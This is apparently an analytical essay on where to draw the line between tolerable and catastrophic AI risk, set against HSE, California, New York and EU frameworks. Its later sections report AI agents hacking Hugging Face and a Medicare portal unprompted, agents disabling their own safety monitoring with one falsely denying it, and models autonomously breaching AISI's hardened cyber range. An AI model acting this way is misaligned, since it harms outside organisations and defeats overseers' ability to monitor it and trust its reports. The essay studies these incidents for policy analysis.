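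The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) turned ideas of this kind into a working method. It first published the method for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards, as its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains. The method divides risks into three regions. The top region contains unacceptable risks, which HSE would rule out whatever their benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. The bottom region contains risks HSE regards as broadly acceptable, such as a yearly chance of death of one in a million. The tolerable region lies between them.

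HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it properly. Whoever runs the activity must assess the risk on the best available evidence, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically in case new knowledge or techniques allow a further reduction. "Reasonably practicable" means that the operator may stop adding precautions only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The UK Ministry of Defence (2013) likewise says that society will take an acceptable risk "as it is", while a tolerable one must be "reduced still further if and when it can be".

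Domestic gas is a good example. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of dying in a gas incident in Britain was about one in 1.5 million, which is lower than HSE's benchmark for a broadly acceptable risk. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some of the deaths occurred when landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, putting tenants, often young people, in danger. The benefit of gas far outweighed the harm, but HSE didn't regard that as a reason to accept deaths that a cheap inspection would have prevented.

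The framework also treats a concentrated risk more severely than a dispersed one. If a chemical plant has 10,000 neighbours and its accidents kill an average of one a century, each neighbour's yearly risk is one in a million, which HSE would consider very low. A second plant with as many neighbours might never kill anyone singly but have a one in 5,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 50. The average death toll and each neighbour's risk are the same as at the first plant, but the second is at the limit of what HSE proposed to tolerate from a major industrial site. This is the reason to separate bounded harms from catastrophes even when the averages look alike, and Altman and HSE agree on it.

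An event can be serious for reasons other than deaths. Slovic and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, which killed nobody immediately but transformed the American nuclear industry. They suggest that people took it as a sign of trouble to come. An AI incident that does limited damage can be alarming for the same reason if it reveals that nobody understood the system as well as they had thought.

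Altman's scheme differs from HSE's mainly in the middle range of risk. He divides risks into those to accept and those not to accept, and he mentions no duty to keep reducing the ones he accepts. The omission may not have been deliberate, since he was speaking in an interview and few people distinguish "accept" from "tolerate" in conversation. The California law that OpenAI had endorsed doesn't settle the question, because its duty to plan for catastrophic risks doesn't cover scams and most other everyday harms. Altman did expect the situation to improve, since he described the harm as occurring while society "figures out the resilience".

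That sentence, however, expects society to deal with the harm, whereas HSE places the duty on whoever creates the risk. If Altman's "accept" leaves the work to banks, schools and victims, it falls well short of what HSE means by tolerating a risk. Standard risk-management terms also distinguish accepting a risk from reducing it. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, and they exclude acceptance because accepting a risk doesn't itself reduce harm.

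Altman could add the missing duty without giving up much of his argument. He could still refuse to promise zero scams and defend public access. He would only have to agree that AI companies must take every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. For instance, if a measure cost the industry $100 million a year and prevented half of the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI, it would save victims about $450 million, and a company working to HSE's standard would have to adopt it. HSE (2025) said that it was reviewing its guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles, so the standard remains current.

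### Resilience as a policy

Governments can adopt resilience policies that limit the damage from attacks, even if they don't stop the attackers. A government can require hospitals to keep copies of their records offline and to practise working on paper, so that an attack on their computers disrupts their work for a day instead of a month. It can also give banks a deadline for refunding fraud victims, or require companies to report attacks so that others can prepare.

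Resilience measures also affect which risks are bounded. An attack that locks a hospital's records is recoverable if the hospital has good backups and may be deadly if it doesn't. The order of events in Altman's remark is therefore a problem, because if some harms become bounded only once society has "figured out" the resilience, then for a while he is asking people to accept harms that aren't bounded yet.

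"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for relying on resilience. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. That would give society time to adapt. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think such policies are hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power and create single points of failure.

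Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email to an employee can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the text they request may be identical. The difference lies in what happens to the email afterwards, so they would put the main defences against misuse in email filters, browsers and the systems the thief is trying to enter. They also point out that earlier tools for finding software flaws automatically helped attackers, but let developers find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them. If the same is true of AI, restricting defenders' access to it could make everyone less safe, and the case for Altman's second premise is stronger than he made it.

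Research on societal adaptation supports a similar policy for a different reason. In "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that as an AI capability becomes cheaper to develop, controlling who has it becomes less feasible, so society must prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. On this account, restrictions and resilience can work together. For example, a company might give a new hacking tool to software makers some months before the public gets it, so that they could repair their products first. Such a delay falls outside the choice Altman presented between broad access and a single lab that doles out the benefits.

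The main objection is that defences may lag behind capability. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a bank has to notice the new fraud, design a check, test it and train its staff. If models improved substantially every six months and the bank needed eighteen months to respond, its defences would always be three generations behind. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that adoption is slow strengthens this objection, because slow adoption gives society time to adapt but also delays defences, and fraud rings don't have to go through procurement to use a new tool.

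They reasonably reply that attackers face bottlenecks too. A perfect fake voice is of little use to a thief who can't move the money, and police and banks can focus on the accounts it passes through. I expect this to help a good deal against fraud, but a hack that spreads by itself may not face such a bottleneck.

The fraud figures give some support to the fear that society's defences will lag. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, according to PPC Land, and HSToday put the rise among people over 60 at 37%, to about $7.7 billion. Better reporting may explain part of this, since the number of complaints rose by 17%. Most of the losses also had no recorded connection to AI. But online fraud is an old problem, and defences against it were evidently not catching up even before AI accounted for much of it.

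A policy of resilience therefore depends most on time, and Altman's support for slowing the development of new models would help provide it. How much time defenders would need is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that some measures that promote resilience, such as the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one were ever built. Spreading AI widely to cope with scams and hacks may therefore make it harder to prevent the loss of control that Altman considers unacceptable.

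## What counts as catastrophic risk and loss of control

Altman's one example of a risk the world should refuse was "a serious loss of control to AI". He didn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk catastrophic, or how likely the harm would have to be. Legislators and AI companies have set some thresholds in laws and safety policies. These differ so much that some events count as catastrophes in one text but not in another.

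### Thresholds in laws and company policies

OpenAI's own bar is the highest. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explained that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also said that its safeguards address many smaller harms, so it hasn't declared everything below the bar acceptable.

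SB 53, the California law that OpenAI endorsed in August, has a much lower threshold. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

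- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes some risks. If a chatbot gave a poisoner instructions that a library book already contained in much the same form, the risk from that information wouldn't count, however many people the poison might kill.

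Lawmakers could have chosen a number other than 50. An earlier draft of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, with the same $1 billion for damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't require the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

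New York's RAISE Act will apply the same definition from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced New York's earlier term with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as damage. Without this rule, somebody might call it a catastrophe when an embarrassing news story cuts a large company's market value by more than $1 billion.

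The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps companies show they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four systemic risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation of people. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, but the code gives no figures for deaths or damage. Speed, chain reactions and damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse are among the features that make a risk more likely to qualify.

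In May 2026, OpenAI published a second threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with these laws. The systemic risks in this document include risks of "severe harm," such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI's older framework uses the same term for thousands of deaths. The company acknowledges that the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, may define catastrophic risk differently. The difference makes some sense, since one document serves to comply with the law and the other guides the company's own decisions. But Altman's "really catastrophic risk" could refer to either threshold, and the two differ by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and 200 for damage.

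| Text | Term | People harmed | Damage | Does the definition name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property losses | Yes, as one of four categories |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property losses | Yes, as evading the control of the developer or user |
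| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Yes, as one of four categories |

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a shipping company's network and destroys $5 billion worth of systems and goods without hurting anyone. This loss is five times California's threshold for damage but at most a fortieth of the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

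Now suppose that criminals direct the same model through the same attack and approve each step. The damage is identical, but the attack no longer meets California's definition, because humans oversaw it and the model didn't evade anybody's control. The EU code would still cover the danger as a cyberattack risk. If a larger attack directed by criminals stopped card payments for weeks and cost the economy $300 billion, it would be severe harm under the Preparedness Framework but would still fall outside California's definition.

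California law treats cyberattacks much as Altman does. He was willing to live with "major hacks" but not with a serious loss of control, and the law likewise treats a hack that people direct differently from one that a model carries out unsupervised. The law is clearer than Altman about weapons. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can be a catastrophic risk under the law even if a person is in charge throughout, while Altman's quoted remarks don't mention such weapons. He would presumably consider them unacceptable, but he would then be accepting some kinds of misuse and rejecting others according to how much harm they could do.

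### Degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control vary even more than the thresholds for harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected a range of them in *The Loss of Control Playbook* for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Under the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, control is lost only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". Under the EU code, it is lost when people can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even temporarily. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended".

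These differences would affect how people classify ordinary events. If an agent escaped from a test and engineers shut it down a week later, the incident would fit the EU's definition but probably not the Singapore one. The senators' bill, read literally, would also cover an AI office assistant that emailed a client without permission. The term is similarly broad in aviation, where loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and pilots often recover from that.

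Stix and colleagues concluded that loss of control has degrees. They and their co-authors reviewed 130 works and found 12 concrete scenarios in them, according to Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They then plotted the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The result was three degrees:

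- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. A shopping agent that keeps placing orders for an afternoon, until the bank blocks the card, would be an example.

- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. An agent might black out several states for two weeks while engineers rebuilt the power companies' control systems by hand.

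- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. The researchers' example is human extinction.

The boundary between the lowest and middle degrees is the economic loss at which US agencies treat an event as a national matter. Stix and colleagues cautioned that none of the boundaries are exact.

The word "bounded" could cause confusion. Altman uses it for risks he would accept, while Apollo Research uses it for losses of control that can be national disasters. Altman might well call the two-week blackout catastrophic, even though engineers eventually ended it.

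The taxonomy also has gaps. The researchers used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, which works poorly for an event that is hard to stop but has cost little so far. A model could, for example, copy itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and then do nothing noticeable, with nobody able to find all the copies. Judged by cost, this would be only a deviation, but most people would still worry about it. Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their say over the future, because they considered it too uncertain. It could be permanent without killing anyone, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three degrees.

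The most natural reading of Altman's word "serious" is that it starts somewhere around the middle degree. If it covered every deviation, an afternoon of unwanted shopping would count as a catastrophe. If he meant only the strict degree, he would be willing to accept any loss of control short of human extinction, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to accept risks that are bounded and understood.

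It would be sensible to add any escape that people can't promptly reverse, even if the system has done little damage, because the harm done so far is a poor guide to the harm a system may do once nobody can stop it. The developer would then have to show that it had stopped the system and every copy of it, and low repair costs alone wouldn't make the event minor.

California's law requires developers to report some losses of control. Those that cause death or bodily injury count as critical safety incidents, which must be reported. So does harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, so an escaped model that destroyed $2 billion worth of property would qualify even if nobody got hurt. An escape that has done no such harm qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed the risk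 of catastrophe had materially increased. The silent copies on rented servers might meet these conditions, depending on how the model got out.

### Size and probability

How worried to be about a harm depends on its probability as well as its size. An asteroid could kill everyone on Earth next year, but people still make long-term plans because the chance is tiny. A threshold of 50 deaths therefore needs a probability to go with it. California's law adds that the risk must be "foreseeable and material", which rules out far-fetched scenarios but doesn't specify a probability. HSE's proposed limit for major industrial sites does specify one, a chance of one in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 people.

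Altman came closest to giving a probability in his interview with *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, which the magazine published on 15 September 2026. According to Sunil, he refused to accept a 10% chance of AI killing people this decade, and he insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. Sunil paraphrased the remark, so it is unclear what Altman meant by "killing people". He probably meant deaths on a huge scale, perhaps of everyone, because 10% would be a very low estimate of the chance that AI kills anyone at all by 2030.

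To compare his figure with others, it helps to convert it into a yearly risk. If the chance of the event is *p* in each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a total of 10% over about four years, *p* is 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or about 2.6% a year. Smaller annual risks also add up. Someone who accepted a risk of 1% a year for ten years would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, which is almost the same as the 10% Altman rejected.

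The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay the same, because models are becoming more capable. Risks of 0.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 6.3% in successive years also add up to about 10%, but the first year would seem quite safe and more than half of the total risk would come in the last. A company that checked only its current risk could have little warning before that risk became intolerable.

Altman's statement leaves open what lower risk he would accept. Someone who refuses a 10% risk might still accept 9% or insist on one in a million. The table lists some possible limits. Its last two columns multiply each probability by the number of deaths, first for a disaster that kills 5,000 people (which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm) and then for one that kills all 8 billion people alive.

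| Risk over four years | Risk per year | Average deaths, if the event kills 5,000 | Average deaths, if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 500 | 800 million |
| 1% | 0.25% | 50 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 5 | 8 million |
| One in a million | One in 4 million | 0.005 | 8,000 |

A single limit can't sensibly apply to both kinds of disaster. A 0.1% risk over four years is one in 4,000 per year, slightly more than HSE proposed to tolerate for an accident that kills 50 people. If HSE's limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that would kill everyone would be one in 800 billion per year. No test of an AI system could support such a figure. Altman could fairly reply that AI may bring far greater benefits than a chemical plant does, so the world might reasonably accept more risk from it. That would be a reason to set a higher limit, but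 he would still have to choose one.

He would also need a way to estimate the risk. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count, and Stix and colleagues declined to give probabilities for their scenarios. OpenAI reports in the Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. But it decides whether a risk is acceptable using capability tiers, safety margins and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The framework doesn't set a maximum probability. Companies that follow the EU code must also estimate probability, but they may use words such as "unlikely", and they choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

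Altman's assurance that OpenAI hasn't taken a 10% risk therefore depends on a judgement that outsiders can't check against a published number. That judgement may well be correct, but if someone thought the true figure was 12%, the framework's criteria couldn't settle the disagreement.

### Safety cases

In the same interview, Altman gave a standard that doesn't require a number. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) summarises him as saying that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible safety case for the model's controllability, monitoring and alignment with human intent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or release. The developer has to make that argument, so a lack of evidence that the model is dangerous isn't enough.

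The developer of an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might claim that the agent can't cause a large loss. To support this, the developer could show that the agent has no access to the shop's bank account beyond refunds of up to $200, that a separate program stops it after 50 refunds an hour, and that staff have tested the stop button. Each piece of evidence supports one step of the argument, and a critic can challenge any step. For example, the agent might be able to get around the limit by creating new customer accounts. If so, the developer must fix the argument before using the agent.

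The alignment part of the case is the hardest to make for a frontier model. "I believe no lab has solved alignment," Altman told *Fortune*, according to Sunil. He added that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they can continue training because "their model is a nice guy". Taken strictly, his two statements would mean stopping all frontier development, because a company would need a credible case for alignment and no company knows how to guarantee it.

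A less drastic reading is that a developer might show that a particular model is aligned well enough for a particular use, just as an engineer can make a sound case for one bridge without a complete theory of how every material fails. Where the evidence on alignment is weak, control and monitoring would have to make up for it. They would be necessary even if somebody solved alignment because, as Stix and colleagues point out, an aligned system can still malfunction. The researchers recommend giving each system only the access and permissions it needs for its task, much as the shop did with refunds.

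This approach becomes harder as models improve, as OpenAI's own tiers for loss of control show. At the first tier, a model can carry out complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. At the second, it works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. A safety case that depends on monitoring would therefore fail for models at the third tier, which need one most. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so the details may change, but the problem would remain under almost any version.

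Altman's standard also applies to training, before there is a finished model to test. The developer has to base its safety case on earlier models and on predictions of what the new one will be able to do. Those predictions can be badly wrong. Altman told *Fortune* that he hadn't expected AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, as soon as an unreleased OpenAI system did. If the head of the company can be surprised by what its models can do, a safety case written before training starts can't be treated as final.

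A developer could instead renew the case during training, testing the model at set points and continuing only if the argument still holds. Companies that follow the EU code already agree to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. OpenAI seems to favour something similar. When it endorsed California's law, it asked the state to add monitoring of models during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

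Existing rules contain much of what a safety case needs, although they don't use the term. Under the EU code, a company must justify in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI has committed to documenting the same two things. For the refund agent, the justification might no longer hold if the shop raised the limit to $20,000. Altman's word "credible" also requires the argument to convince somebody, but he didn't specify whom.

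### Whether Altman changed his position

In September, Altman wanted a safety case before training, and in October he asked the world to accept "some bad things". *Fortune*'s phrase "tone shift", which Sunil reported, could suggest that Altman had relaxed his position between the two months.

Altman's two positions are consistent if they concern different classes of risk. The harms he tolerated in October were hacks, misuse and scams, and a person could accept these while refusing a 10% chance of mass death. He repeated that refusal in October, when he rejected "the really catastrophic risk". His September promise, "we will not put the world in harm's way", is also about the world as a whole rather than individual customers.

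Shontell and Bordelon also asked Altman different questions. Shontell interviewed him after a week of alarming news about AI and asked whether business demands could ever override OpenAI's safeguards. Bordelon asked how he differed from Amodei, which gave him an opening to stress the downsides of too much caution. Most people would sound more careful in the first conversation than in the second. *Fortune*'s phrase fairly describes his tone, but his quoted remarks in October don't show that he had lowered his standard for catastrophic risk. A statement that OpenAI could train a model without a safety case, or that a 10% risk was now worth taking, would be evidence of that, and he said nothing close to either in those remarks.

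However, Altman put no number on his line, which makes it easy to be consistent about, and the two interviews suggest different judgments of a case in which one of OpenAI's own models hacks another company without instructions. In September, he wanted OpenAI to show that people could control a model before the company trained or released it. In October, he refused to promise that there would be no major hacks. The damage from such a hack might be limited enough to be tolerable by the October standard, but the safety case for that model would have been wrong.

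## Hacks and gradual harms that test the line

By the time Altman spoke to Politico, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. He was prepared to tolerate hacks but not serious failures of control, and each intrusion was both a hack and a failure of control. Hacks by people using very capable models are also hard to place on either side of his line, though for a different reason, as are small harms that add up.

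### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model used only internally, took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills at the time and said they were trying to complete the tests. Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, adds that they were looking for the answers to a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

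The damage was modest. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that the agents read no customer records except technical data about searches, and that Hugging Face found no sign of harm to unrelated models and datasets its customers use. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

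It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Smith reports that Reuters dated the intrusion to 11–13 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

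OpenAI (2026) says it had the security company CrowdStrike check its account of the intrusion, and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to help assess the models' behaviour. Axios reported that warning signs had appeared weeks beforehand, and that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was doing a more ordinary task on 19 June, researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's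 public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept a way back in.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It didn't tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff there opened the email a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the delay, and the Australian side for the rest.

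Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure of the breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The headline of Hollingworth's article also listed three other government systems as potentially compromised. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

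Two days after the Politico interview appeared, Altman said OpenAI would disclose further incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

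Anthropic's four incidents resembled the one at Hugging Face more than the one in Australia. They too happened during cybersecurity tests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. The models had been asked to hack something, but not the systems they entered. Independent testers have had the same trouble. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

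### Three readings of the line

Altman didn't explain how to sort a case that is both a hack and a failure of control. Readers could interpret his words in at least three ways, sorting the case by the size of the damage, its cause, or the future danger it signals.

The easiest way to sort the incidents is by damage, and Altman's 6 October remark about the severity of the remaining incidents suggests that he does this at least sometimes. By that measure, every known intrusion was tolerable. Hugging Face repaired its systems, the Medicare agent apparently saw no patient records, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring did no known damage outside the company.

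But Altman advised people to accept bounded *risks*, and whether a risk is bounded depends on the worst that could have happened. The damage at Hugging Face was small partly because the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to delete anything. Agents with the same access but a different task could have done far more harm. For example, if they had set out to corrupt the datasets that other companies use to train their models, Hugging Face might still have been looking for the changes months later. Damage also takes time to measure. Nobody in the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach for nearly three months after it happened, so nobody there could have said how large it was.

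Sorting by cause makes a hack tolerable if a person ordered it and unacceptable if an AI system did it unprompted. This fits Altman's reason for tolerating some harm, which was that people get the benefits of AI and the freedom to use it as they choose. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware is abusing that freedom, but nobody was exercising it in the Hugging Face intrusion. The model that did most of the hacking wasn't available to the public, so the intrusion would have happened even if OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT from every user. Harm of this kind doesn't result from broad access, so Altman's argument gives no reason to accept it.

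Taken strictly, though, the test rules out too much. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The user had approved neither action. This was a failure of control, but hardly one that the world must prevent no matter what. Altman presumably excludes it with the word "serious", but then seriousness has to be judged by something other than the cause.

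The test is also too lenient towards people. Under it, if a gang told an agent to shut down a hospital's computers, the hack would be tolerable, while an agent that did less damage on its own initiative would cross the line.

The third way is to treat each event as evidence about the next one. The damage then matters less than what the event reveals about a developer's ability to control its systems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's controls are inadequate. Suppose also that, in any three months, agents tamper with its monitoring with a probability of 60% if the controls are inadequate and 10% if they are adequate. If tampering occurs, the chance that the controls are inadequate becomes

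(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

It has tripled to 60%, and the calculation doesn't use the amount of damage. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any event that is much more likely when controls are bad.

On this reading, the cases rank differently. The Medicare breach did less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion but is in one way more worrying, because nobody had asked the Medicare agent to hack anything. The weakened monitoring harmed no outsider, but it may be the worst sign because a safety case for a powerful model is likely to depend on monitoring.

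| Case | By damage | By cause | By what it warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Tolerable, since the company could repair its systems | Not tolerable | Serious: the models left their test, and OpenAI may not have noticed for days |
| Medicare portal | Tolerable, since the agent apparently saw no patient records | Not tolerable | Serious: a research task turned into a hack, and OpenAI took weeks to find it |
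| OpenAI's weakened monitoring | Tolerable, with no known outside damage | Not tolerable | Very serious: monitoring is what catches other failures |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Probably tolerable | Not tolerable | Fairly serious, though the tests called for hacking |
| Gym bookings | Tolerable | Not tolerable, unless "serious" excludes it | Mild: the assistant had little power |

Judging events as warnings is unreliable because people can interpret almost any event to fit what they already believe about the dangers of AI. Altman had a point when he warned against reading too much into the Hugging Face breach, because models under test sometimes run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and tests are meant to find failures. A single incident might also be a fluke. Nineteen incidents are harder to dismiss, but OpenAI found them among billions of runs, so such behaviour may be very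 unlikely in any one run.

Independent tests can help settle whether the behaviour is becoming more common, and a trend across models is better evidence of that than any one break-in. On 28 September AISI published a study of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a supplier's product to reach its customers. AISI, which has no product to defend, reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attempts of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

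OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a warning. It paused training in August, which would have been a very odd response if its only concern had been the loss of some search data. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said, according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. His line probably works best with two tests. When people do harm with AI, the size of the possible damage matters most. When a system does something harmful that nobody asked for, the question should be what it might do next time with more power or a different task.

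### Hacks by people with very capable models

A hack that a person orders can still be catastrophic if the model is good enough. On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest test so far of what OpenAI's models can do. The test took place on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network built for practising attacks) that imitates the network of a well-protected company.

Zero Energy took five months to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for a model to find, but Zero Energy contained none that its builders knew of. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wrote in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its purpose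 was to test whether a model could discover its own way in alone.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer Astra needed less than 40% of its predecessor's time and money. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

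The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with alert staff might have noticed the attack within the first hour and stopped it. The sample is also small. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were only 78%, it would succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time.

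Still, progress has been very fast. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulated a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that less than eight months later, a model succeeded every time against a hardened network.

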